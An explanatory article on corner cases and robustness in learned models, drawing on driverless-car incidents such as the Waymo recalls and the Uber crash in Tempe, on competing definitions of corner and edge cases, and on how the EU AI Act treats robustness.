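# Corner cases in AI models and the handling of AI incidents

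## Learned models and why average accuracy hides rare failures

Researchers disagree about the exact definition of a corner case, but it is roughly a rare or unusual input on which a learned model is likely to fail even though it does well on average. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Such models find pedestrians in camera images, read medical scans and answer questions in plain language. Many of their failures on rare inputs have no consequences. A failure that does harm is an AI incident, and the organisation that built or runs the system has to deal with it.

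One example comes from Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. On 11 December 2023 a tow truck there was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car travelling in that lane hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a defect notice to the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of where the towed vehicle would go next. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software made this error because the pickup persistently pointed in a different direction from the truck pulling it.

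Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is believable: its cars had driven over 10 million miles without a driver by the time it announced the recall. But the second collision matters more than the low speeds suggest. Two human drivers who come upon the same odd vehicle are two more or less separate chances of a mistake. Two cars with the same software are closer to one chance taken twice, and 444 vehicles carried that software. (Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty, so outsiders cannot tell from the notice whether a learned model or a hand-written rule made the bad prediction. The problem has the same shape either way.)

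### How a model learns, and how developers test it

Developers start with a training set: a large number of inputs, each paired with the right answer. They also choose a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong a single output is. If x is an input, y the right answer and f(x) the model's output, then training looks for the version of f that makes the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

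average loss = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In practice, a computer processes the examples in small batches. For each batch, it calculates whether to raise or lower each of the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss slightly, and adjusts them accordingly. It repeats this many times.

Because each example has a weight of only 1/n, rare inputs have little effect on the average loss. If the examples are sorted into groups, such as daylight scenes, night scenes and scenes with a badly towed pickup, the average loss is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by its share of the data. A group that makes up one example in a thousand contributes a thousandth of its average loss to the total, so even a large improvement on it hardly changes the figure that training minimises. A big model may still fit the few rare examples it has, sometimes by memorising them. This gives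 little assurance about the next input of the same kind, because a handful of examples provides little information about what such inputs have in common.

Memorising is also why developers need a test set. They keep part of the data out of training, run the finished model on it and count the errors. They usually shuffle one collection and split it in two, so both parts come from the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of inputs from which the training examples were drawn. If the test examples are a random sample from that source, the model's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on further inputs from the same source. The estimate covers only the average error, and only for inputs from that source.

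### A thousand errors in a million

Suppose a model that looks for obstacles in road images is right 99.9% of the time, so it makes 1,000 errors over a million images. Suppose also that 2,000 of those images show a pedestrian at night. Both columns of the table below are consistent with that accuracy. The numbers are invented, including the judgement in the last row that a missed pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as any other error.

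| | Errors scattered at random | Errors all on pedestrians at night |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 2,000 night pedestrians | 2 | 1,000 |
| Error rate on those images | 0.1% | 50% |
| Errors on the other 998,000 images | 998 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all images | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Total harm | 2,998 | 1,000,000 |

A developer who compares the two models by accuracy has no reason to prefer either, although one causes over 300 times as much harm as the other. Accuracy also gives developers little reason to fix the worse model, because it would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point if the model detected every pedestrian it now misses.

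Measured crash rates show a similar gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared cars that brake automatically for pedestrians with cars that do not. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that the equipped cars had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall. There was no difference on unlit roads at night, which the overall figure hides. These results also depend on the cars' headlights and brakes, not just on any learned detector. The systems have since improved. In night-time tests by the motoring organisation AAA, they avoided no impacts in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

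The obvious remedy is to report the error rate for each group separately, but rare groups are small. A random test set of 10,000 images from the example above would contain about 20 pedestrians at night. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a study of pedestrian detection, selected images for a safety audit by their estimated risk instead of at random. The selected images did contain more missed pedestrians, but they included too few night or glare images for the study to give results for either condition.

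Choosing the wrong groups can also hide important failures. Pedestrian detection benchmarks often score models on a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) points out that this subset can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. The paper argues for subsets built around the people most at risk, which seems right but requires deciding in advance who those people are.

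### When the world differs from the training data

Unlike in the example so far, the inputs a system receives in use often come from a different distribution than its training data. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can be just a change in proportions. Suppose the operator in the example sends its cars out more at night, so that night pedestrians rise from 0.2% of images to 2%. The model with scattered errors stays at 99.9% accuracy, but the one that misses half of all night pedestrians now makes 10,000 errors per million images and drops to 99.0%, even though its parameters have not changed and every image is of a familiar type.

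An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the training set. One can appear without any measurable shift in the overall data. For example, a pickup travelling backwards at an angle doesn't change the statistics of Phoenix traffic. The boundary between rare and out-of-distribution inputs is blurred because a finite training set has gaps. Human intuition is also a poor guide to where that boundary lies. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothing that makes people stand out to drivers, such as a road worker's reflective stripes, may hide them from automatic braking systems.

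Engineers try to limit such surprises by specifying an operational design domain, which is the set of speeds, road types, areas and weather conditions the system is designed for. Designers choose this domain, but the training distribution depends on the data, so the two may not match. Even if they match well, other parts of the system can still fail.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The crash happened inside the stated domain. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that Uber had limited its tests in the area to 45 mph, to mapped routes without highways and to weather without heavy rain or snow, but had not restricted testing in the dark. Few pedestrians used that road. A one-day count found 66 along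 the stretch, a number probably raised by a musical event nearby, compared with about 16,800 vehicles a day in one direction.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. It then classified her as a bicycle, as unknown, and as a bicycle again. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. When it finally placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, a rule that Uber had added to guard against false alarms delayed braking for one second. Uber relied on the human operator to handle emergencies, but the operator was looking down. Misclassification began the sequence, but hand-written rules turned the changing labels into a failure to respond to her in time, and better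 average accuracy in the classifier would not necessarily have changed those rules.

After a failure, a company can also restrict the conditions in which its system operates. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it began the same day to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. It was still developing a final remedy. The software had recognised the hazard but responded wrongly, so the temporary fix was to keep the cars away from such hazards.

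### Two kinds of uncertainty

It would help if a model could flag inputs that its training did not prepare it for. Most classifiers output a probability with each answer, but that number combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. Two scenes with a person at the kerb can look identical to the cameras, yet the person may step out in one and stay put in the other. More examples improve the estimate of how often people step out, but they do not reveal what a particular person will do. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. It is high for a badly towed pickup if the training set contains only three of them, and three thousand more examples would reduce it greatly.

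A 50% forecast of heads is reasonable both for a coin that has landed heads in five thousand of ten thousand tosses and for a coin that nobody has tossed, but only the first forecast is based on observed tosses. A learned model's forecast can be worse than the one for the untossed coin, because training constrains the output only through the training examples. Far from those examples, the model may output 99% as easily as 50%.

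The distinction is less clear than it looks with the coins, because it depends on what information the model gets. *BoardSafety* (2026) tested six language models on whether a given operation is safe for a given electronics development board, a small circuit board for building prototypes. Some of the questions lacked a fact needed for the answer, and the correct response to those was to withhold a verdict. Further training on similar questions would not supply a voltage that the question omits, though a person could look it up. The six models got between 0 and 19.5% of these questions right, against 66.4 to 84.1% of those in which the operation broke a limit. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, did best on the questions with missing facts, getting 8 out of 41 right, while its accuracy over the whole test was 69.13%. Forty-one questions is a small sample, but all six models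 did badly on them, and the overall score does not show this.

### The argument against testing for the average

Four Google researchers argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) that testing for average error makes this blindness worse because it "actively discourages" researchers from looking for corner cases. (Google Research lists a version with a nearly identical abstract as Greer's *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* (2022).) The researchers accept that a held-out test set guards against memorising, but object that the usual score averages over too much. It gives every example the same weight, so errors on common inputs dominate. It ignores context, such as whether a cyclist is in the picture when a stop-sign detector is tested. It also treats all errors alike, although mistaking a person for an animal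 is not equivalent to mistaking a cat for a dog.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that testing against distribution shift does not solve this problem, because it replaces one reference distribution with another and then averages again. They contrast it with software testing, where an engineer who knows what a piece of code should do writes tests for the conditions likely to break it. Unit tests check small components in isolation, and other tests check the components together, because errors can compound in ways that isolated tests miss, as they did in Tempe. Language researchers once worked in a similar way. A 1986 proposal, for example, combined a random sample of sentences with a set of deliberate rewordings of a single sentence. Rostamzadeh and colleagues think the success of statistical methods in the 1990s pushed such practices aside.

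It is a short position paper without an experiment, and its claim about what discourages researchers rests on an interpretation of the field. It cites a fair amount of work on rare inputs and on subgroups of people, but describes that work as too disconnected from ordinary development. Averages can also be defended. If we multiply each group's share by its error rate and by the harm per error, then add up the results, the average counts exactly what it should, as in the last row of the table. But this requires knowing the share and the harm for every group that matters, and nobody had either number beforehand for a pickup towed backwards.

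The comparison with software has limits too. An engineer can read ordinary code to see where it branches, and can usually say what the correct output would be. People tend to use learned models for tasks where they cannot write the rule down. A model that passes on one picture of a pedestrian at night may fail on a slightly different one, and retraining to fix one failure can introduce another. Hand-picked tests also don't show how often a failure will occur in use. Developers therefore need a random sample to estimate the failure rate, and hand-picked tests to find failures too rare to appear in the sample. The paper makes a persuasive case that testing for rare failures gets too little attention, but a weaker case that software engineering already has the method for it.

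### From a rare failure to an organisation's problem

No test set can contain every case, so some corner cases first appear in use. Someone then has to notice the failure, stop it from happening again and correct its cause. The Phoenix failure was easy to notice because it caused collisions. Waymo's staff referred the collisions to an internal safety process, began installing new software nine days later and had updated every car by 12 January 2024.

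Failures without a collision are easier to miss and can be harder to stop. In July 2026 Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy.

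Even a completed fix may not work. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a December 2025 recall of software that let cars drive on after stopping for a school bus, while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

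## What counts as a corner case

Engineers used the terms "edge case" and "corner case" long before they tested learned models. In the older sense, an edge case puts one operating parameter at its limit, and a corner case puts several at their limits at once. A chip designer, for example, may worry about transistor speed (which varies in manufacturing), supply voltage and temperature. The permitted ranges of these three parameters form a box. A chip running at its highest permitted temperature is on one side of the box, and a chip with the slowest permitted transistors, the highest temperature and the lowest voltage is in a corner. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, so n parameters give 2ⁿ corners, which is 8 for the chip, 1,024 for ten parameters and over a billion for thirty. Designers test the corners separately because heat and low voltage may each slow a chip by a tolerable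 amount but together slow it too much.

The terms became less consistent when engineers applied them to automated driving. BSI's *Corner case* (2020), an entry in a vocabulary from the British standards body, went through three versions in ten months. The January version covered values that a system can handle individually but that challenge it in combination. By October the entry read "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" and no longer mentioned what the system can do. A rare combination that a system handles perfectly is therefore a corner case under the October version but not under the January one. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) reserves that term for a single rare value, and its note describes a corner case as a combination of rare values. This is narrower than the October version because each value must itself be rare.

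*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder et al., 2024) gives the example of moderate rain on a curved road with dense traffic and sudden braking. Each of these conditions is ordinary, so the combination fits BSI's main definition of a corner case but not the note. Rahmani and colleagues found no unified definition of an edge case either. Their survey covers work on both edge cases and corner cases because researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

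*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines the terms differently. It treats a corner case as a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway, and an edge case as any rare situation that needs specific design work before the system can handle it safely, whether or not a parameter is at its limit. The icy road with the pedestrian is therefore an edge case only if the combination is rare and affects the system in a new way. Rarity depends on the size of the fleet. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once a century, but a fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet it about once a week.

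### Why images and text have no useful corners

The engineering sense applies only to parameters with meaningful limits, which the raw input of a learned model lacks. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. Its corners are the images in which every number takes its lowest or highest value. Almost all of these 2 to the power of 3,000,000 images look like coloured static. No camera on a road will record one, whereas a photograph of a person in a bear costume can have ordinary values in every pixel. The engineering sense fits text even less well, because words have no lowest or highest value. A prompt that reaches the maximum length is an edge case in the engineering sense, but a short question can be much harder to answer than a long one.

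Developers can describe the scene instead of the pixels, using parameters such as the amount of rain, the height of the sun and the number of pedestrians. These parameters do have corners, and testers can check how many combinations their tests cover. But someone has to choose the parameters first. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein et al., 2021) discusses tables that list the features of an operational design domain and their possible values. Combining the entries produces unusual scenes, but many corner cases involve something that nobody put in the table. To include the pickup in Phoenix, for example, a table would have needed an entry for the angle between a towed vehicle and its tow truck. These tables also cannot represent a case that unfolds over time, such as a pedestrian who disappears behind a turning car and is still crossing when it has passed.

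### Definitions for learned models

*Corner cases in machine learning processes*, a 2024 article by Florian Heidecker and colleagues, sorts definitions of corner cases for learned models into four groups, based on the model's errors, relevance to the task, novelty, or value for further training.

The simplest definitions equate a corner case with an error. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for AI safety, applies the term to inputs that lead to unexpected or incorrect behaviour. Rajamani's *Toward Detecting and Addressing Corner Cases in Deep Learning Based Medical Image Segmentation* applies it to medical images in which the model marks out the wrong area. These definitions are easy to apply when someone knows the right answer. For cases where nobody does, the survey describes a substitute test, which alters an image, gives it to three different models and counts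 it as a corner case if their answers differ. However, models trained on similar data may agree on the wrong answer. By these definitions, no model has ever handled a corner case, and nobody can collect corner cases for a test until a model fails on them.

Definitions by relevance leave out errors that do not matter for the task. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an aircraft that flies into a car camera's view. The software may be unable to predict the aircraft, but it does not affect the driving. Neither does a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) quotes the resulting definition, under which a corner case exists if "there is a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location".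 In Bolte and colleagues' proposed system, one network predicts the next video frame from earlier frames, and another labels each pixel as road, person, car and so on. A large difference between the predicted frame and the real one counts as a corner case only if it involves a relevant class close to where the car is going.

The requirement that the object be unpredictable is doubtful. Bolte and colleagues reason that a system will act adequately if it can predict a situation, but the Waymo car on the flooded road had detected the water and drove on anyway. Bolte and colleagues also limited the relevant classes in their experiments to eight kinds of mobile objects, including people, cars and bicycles. That leaves out lost cargo on the road, which Breitenstein and colleagues name among the classic situations that drivers fear.

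Breitenstein and colleagues adopt this definition and sort corner cases into five levels, from those that should be easiest to detect to those that should be hardest.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the image values | A leaf on the windscreen; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | Piles of snow; traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
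| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street; a pedestrian on crutches |
| Scene | Known things in unusual places or numbers | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person who steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The examples are meant to guide people who record test data, and they do that well, but they apply the definition unevenly. The list includes an open railway crossing because the model has never seen one, although it poses no danger. It also includes overtaking a cyclist, which the model has seen before, because this can be dangerous. A rush-hour traffic jam counts as an anomaly, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that the automated driving systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

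Schmidt and colleagues object that a list of examples ignores what the model has been trained on. They therefore treat an input as a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero, which puts them in the novelty group. A novel input need not be rare or difficult. Rahmani and colleagues mention e-scooters, which were new when they arrived on the streets even where they were not rare. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly, but it causes the car no trouble.

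Since 2019, Koopman has moved towards defining edge cases by their novelty. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road, such as heavy parkas for a model trained in summer. This definition is useful because it stops a company from dismissing a failure by saying the situation was rare. But Koopman also holds that any mistake an automated vehicle makes without an equipment defect shows by definition that it has met an edge case. That makes insufficient training the explanation for every such mistake, and no evidence could count against it.

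One of his own examples is hard to fit to the rule. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes how a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, approached a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026. The system sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The request for help was reasonable, and the wrong answer came from a person. The case could still fit the rule on the grounds that a well-trained model would not have needed help, but an investigator would then learn very little from the label about what went wrong.

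The remaining group defines corner cases by their value for training. Developers can rarely afford to label all their recordings, so they look for the examples that would improve the model most. The 2024 article places the definition in *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) in this group. It also notes that the most useful examples need not be particularly rare, and may just be varied or representative. These definitions therefore help developers decide how to spend a labelling budget but are a poor guide to finding danger, since a model may learn more from a redesigned road sign that appears on every street than from a single wrong-way driver.

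### A definition with a threshold

The article tries to unite these ideas. It describes corner cases as inputs that matter for the task, that leave the model highly uncertain, and that would be expected to improve it if the training set contained more of them. Its formal definition weights the loss by relevance:

weighted loss at x = Σ p(y | x) · w(x, y, c) · L(ŷ, y)

The sum runs over all possible right answers y. For each one, p(y | x) is the probability that it is right for the input x, and L(ŷ, y) is the loss if the prediction is ŷ. The weight w expresses how much the case matters and can depend on the input, the right answer and the context c, such as the distance to a pedestrian. A relevant input is a corner case if the sum exceeds a threshold τ that the developer chooses.

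If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the weight is the same whichever answer is right, the sum is the weight times the probability of error. Suppose this probability is 0.3 for each of two pedestrians, one directly ahead and one far down the road. If the near pedestrian has a weight of 5 and the distant one a weight of 0.5, their scores are 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With τ = 1, only the near pedestrian is a corner case.

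The article uses a toy problem to show the purpose of the weights. In it, a classifier divides points on a plane into red and blue. Without weights, the expected loss is high all along the boundary between the colours, where many points are ambiguous but unimportant. The weights lower the scores of these points and raise those of important points further from the boundary.

### Confident errors

If the model is wrong about the near pedestrian but outputs an error probability of only 0.01, the score is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, well below the threshold. The score therefore ranks this input as safer than a distant pedestrian, even though inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence are among the most dangerous.

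Koopman's team found such inputs for an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman also warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in edge cases. Bolte and colleagues similarly point out that networks that label images assign even an unknown object to one of the classes they were trained on.

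Whether this is a flaw in the definition depends on which predictor's probabilities it uses. The wording refers to the Bayes predictor, the best possible predictor, which has the true probability of every answer and picks the output with the lowest expected loss. Taken literally, this wording makes the problem worse. A person in a yellow raincoat is plainly a person, so an ideal predictor would always recognise her, and she would score zero however often the actual model misses her. A pedestrian at the kerb who is equally likely to step out or stay put would score 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, because even an ideal predictor can't predict which will happen. The definition would then select for aleatoric uncertainty, which more training does not reduce, but the article's description in words requires that more training examples help.

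Elsewhere the article uses estimated probabilities. A trained classifier produces the scores in the toy problem, and the article proposes computing scores during operation, when nobody supplies the right answers. *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues, 2024) tests a related method on two collections of images, using only the model's uncertainty to pick out objects that it had probably located or classified wrongly. In the first results, a model retrained on data selected this way did better than the baseline. So a model's uncertainty can help developers find some of its errors, but not the ones it makes with confidence.

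Testers who know the right answers can use the observed error rate instead. If the model misses nine out of ten people in yellow raincoats, this case scores 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and the definition gives the sensible result. This seems to be the best reading of the definition, and it is close to what the article recommends for testing. But it only works if someone has already thought of yellow raincoats and labelled enough pictures of them.

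The article's answer to unreliable probabilities is calibration, which means adjusting a model's reported probabilities until they match how often it is right. This has limited benefit because calibration is a property of averages. Suppose a model reports an error probability of 0.01 for each of 100,000 pictures and is wrong on 1,000 of them. It is perfectly calibrated on these pictures, but it could be wrong on all 500 that show people in yellow raincoats and on only 500 of the other 99,500. Each raincoat picture would still score 0.05.

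Temperature scaling, a common technique, has the same limit. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number T, which developers fit on labelled data. With two classes and T = 2, a reported error probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.09, and the score for a near pedestrian rises to about 0.46, which is still too low. Raising the score to 1 would require a T of about 3.3, which would also raise the score of every other near pedestrian with a reported error probability of 0.01, including those the model recognises correctly. The article warns that calibration is useless if the inputs in operation come from a different distribution than the calibration data. Such a mismatch is likely with new kinds of input.

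### Who chooses the weights

In the example with two pedestrians, the distant pedestrian has a weight of 0.5. The error probability cannot exceed 1, so her score cannot exceed 0.5. With τ = 1 she will never be a corner case, even if the model misses her every time. That may be acceptable in a car park, but at 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet a second and would reach a pedestrian 300 feet away in about three seconds. Including the confident error would require lowering τ to just under 0.05, which would also include almost every near pedestrian whose reported error probability is 1% or more.

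The right weights also differ between products. *Exploring ML testing in practice (2022)* reports on work with the company Axis Communications, where practitioners considered the corner case of a person who moves strangely to avoid detection. Noticing this person would be critical for a security camera. Such rare behaviour matters less for a system that counts people, and there the practitioners were more interested in merely under-represented scenarios.

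Schmidt and colleagues object that the relevance weights are ambiguous and that the definition depends on a specific model. This dependence seems to me to reflect the subject more than a fault in the definition, since different models fail on different inputs.

The ambiguity is a real drawback, but a definition without weights still makes an unstated judgement, because it treats misreading an advertising poster and failing to detect a child as equally serious.

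### Hard cases

The definitions come apart most clearly on awkward inputs. The table applies five of them to the same five cases.

| | Rare combination of conditions | Model's output is wrong | Relevant and unpredictable (Bolte) | New to the model | More examples would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person printed on a taxi | No | Depends on the task | No, if the taxi moves normally | Only if training lacked such adverts | Yes |
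| Three-wheeled vehicle | No | Yes, if the only labels are car and motorbike | Only if it moves unpredictably | Often | Only with a suitable label |
| Deliberately altered image | No | Yes, if the attack works | Not as a rule | Yes, though people see nothing new | Yes, against similar alterations |
| Common input that the model always gets wrong | No | Yes | Only if unpredictable | Not if training included it | Not if training had plenty |
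| Rare input that the model handles well | Yes | No | No, if the system can predict it | Possibly | Very little |

The person on the taxi comes from the 2024 article, in which a pedestrian detection model detects the figure in an advertisement on a taxi. According to the article, the model has technically done nothing wrong, since the picture does show a person. The detection is an error only because the task is to find people who could be hit. The case is relevant because a car that brakes for the advertisement may cause a collision. Bolte's definition misses it, however, because a system that predicts the taxi's movement will also predict the movement of the figure on its door.

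The model may get the three-wheeler wrong because its list of labels is incomplete. If it can answer only "car" or "motorbike", no amount of training will produce a right answer. How much a labelling mistake matters depends on what the rest of the system does with the label. Calling the three-wheeler a car or a motorbike may be harmless, because a self-driving car should keep its distance from either. In Tempe, the software's switching between labels was harmful because each change erased the record of the woman's movement.

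The article doesn't settle whether deliberately altered images, in which an attacker adds a pattern too faint for people to notice, count as corner cases. It first lists them as a type of corner case, but later suggests that they may not be classic ones because someone made them to attack the model. The formal definition gives no firm answer either. An ideal predictor would still recognise an altered stop sign, and the attacked model may be confident in its wrong answer, so the measures based on these two score low and only the observed errors score high.

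In the last two rows, the classification depends on rarity. Koopman, Kane and Black mention a light haze that a person would hardly notice but that makes a perception system fail. A developer who searches only for extreme weather will not find it. They do not count a rare combination as an edge case if the system handles it without special design work, whereas BSI's October 2020 wording does count it as a corner case. The haze matters more for safety. Across the table, the two conditions that work best are that the input matters for the task and that the model is likely to fail on it, with failure judged by actual results rather than the model's confidence. Rarity is a poor condition, although it explains why developers overlook many such inputs.

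### Language models

Most of these definitions come from driving, and some depend on features of a road scene, such as location and movement, that a question to a chatbot lacks. For example, some BoardSafety questions ask whether an operation is safe for an electronics board but omit a fact needed for the answer, such as a voltage. The models tested seldom withheld a verdict on these questions, although that was the right response.

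This is a corner case if the criterion is error. If the criterion is novelty, it is doubtful, because the wording is ordinary and the difficulty comes from missing information. Relevance is even harder to judge. A car's camera shows how far away a pedestrian is, but the text of a question does not show whether it came from a student revising for an exam or from someone about to connect a power supply. Judging relevance therefore requires knowing who uses the system and for what.

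The formal definition also depends on which answers the developer allows. If the model must choose between "safe" and "unsafe", even an ideal predictor may be wrong half the time, and the question scores high. If the developer also allows "cannot tell", an ideal predictor always gives that answer and the question scores zero.

The engineering sense works better for program code. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026) scores language models on the share of a program's edge cases they find when they analyse it. These include conditions at an exact boundary, such as x = 10, and conditions that combine three or more constraints, which are close to the old edges and corners. Sensor failures, counterintuitive outcomes and safety violations also count. There is a total to measure against because the method divides the program's behaviour into regions. Nobody can divide up everything a person might type into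 a chatbot in this way, so there is no comparable total for a language model's own corner cases, the inputs on which it fails.

### When a model has learned the case

Several researchers hold that a corner case stops being one once the developers have dealt with it. Schmidt and colleagues consider it enough to add the data to the training set. Under the 2024 article's stricter definition, an input becomes a common sample when it no longer meets the conditions of high uncertainty, relevance and value for training. Koopman, Kane and Black say that an edge case, by definition, stops being one once it has been identified and handled. In the engineering sense, handling a corner case doesn't change its status, since a chip that runs hot at low voltage is in the same corner whether or not it works.

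Adding data about a situation to the training set is not enough to stop it from being a corner case. Koopman cites a school district's attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, which did not work. He suspects that when a system is trained as a single whole, from sensors to driving, it is hard to find the data that would correct a bad behavior. If the definition depended only on what the training set contains, school buses would no longer count as a corner case even though the cars still fail to stop for them.

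It makes more sense to define a corner case relative to a particular version of a model and its observed failures. A school bus can then be a corner case for one version, stop being one in the next, and become one again if later retraining undoes the improvement. Once the school bus loses the label, though, testers may stop testing for it. The edge cases left unresolved also depend on where and at what time of year development takes place, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out.

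A situation remains a corner case in this sense even after a system is restricted from operating where it occurs. Waymo began keeping its cars away from flooded roads, which made them less likely to encounter one, but a flooded road was still a corner case for the software.

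## What robustness means and how it is tested

Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs change in a stated way. A pedestrian detector may cope with fog but fail when the manufacturer fits a new camera, so a developer who calls it robust needs to say which change they mean. Researchers study three kinds of change, each with its own formula and tests.

### Three meanings

The strictest meaning allows no change of output anywhere near an input. If d(x, x′) is the distance between an input x and an altered version x′, the model f is robust at x when

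f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The tester chooses ε and the distance. Two common distances for images are the largest change to any single number in the image (L∞) and the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L₂). The condition is worst-case, because a single altered image that changes the answer breaks it. Nobody can try every x′, so testers usually run a program that searches for one that changes the answer. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), for example, reports results for searches limited by each distance. If a search finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. The formula also doesn't include the right answer, so a model that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies it for any ε. Testers therefore count only the inputs that the model also gets right.

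The second meaning is average error under a fixed list of disturbances, such as fog, blur and noise. If E(c, s) is the error rate on test images with disturbance c at strength s, and there are C disturbances and S strengths, then

average error = (1 / (C · S)) · Σ E(c, s)

The third is performance under distribution shift. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution of the inputs in use, the quantity of interest is

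error on Q = average of L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from Q

and testers compare it with the same average over P. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. A model can also cause the shift itself. Film recommendations influence what people watch, and their viewing then becomes the model's next input.

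The first two meanings can differ greatly, as a simple model shows. Suppose the model multiplies each of the three million numbers in an image by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. The weights all have the same size w, but some are positive and some negative, and each number in the image may change by at most ε. If every change pushes the total in the same direction, the total moves by 3,000,000 · wε. If the directions are random, most changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √3,000,000 · wε, or roughly 1,700 · wε. The worst change therefore moves the total about 1,700 times as far as random noise of the same strength. Such a model can perform very well on average on noisy images even if, for nearly every image, some change of at most ε per number would make its output wrong.

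Real networks are more complicated, but there too a defence can fail under the first meaning of robustness and still be useful under the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found that a defence against deliberately altered images still helped considerably against common disturbances after attackers had found a way round it.

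Success on both is weak evidence of success on the third. A detector can pass every noise and fog test on its summer images and still miss people in winter parkas, because those tests don't change what people are wearing. A model can also do well on the third and still be vulnerable to tiny alterations. If the hospital's new machine takes clearer pictures, the model may make fewer errors on Q even though such alterations still change its answers.

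### Article 15, accuracy and reliability

European law divides the subject differently. Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices and in university admission decisions. Paragraph 4, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 separately requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter what a system does, for example with inputs designed to cause mistakes.

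Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act treats unintended causes as a matter of robustness and deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity. On this reading, the second and third meanings belong to paragraph 4, and most tests of the first belong to paragraph 5. If a car misreads a stop sign because of dirt, that is a robustness problem, but if someone altered the sign to fool the car, it is a cybersecurity problem.

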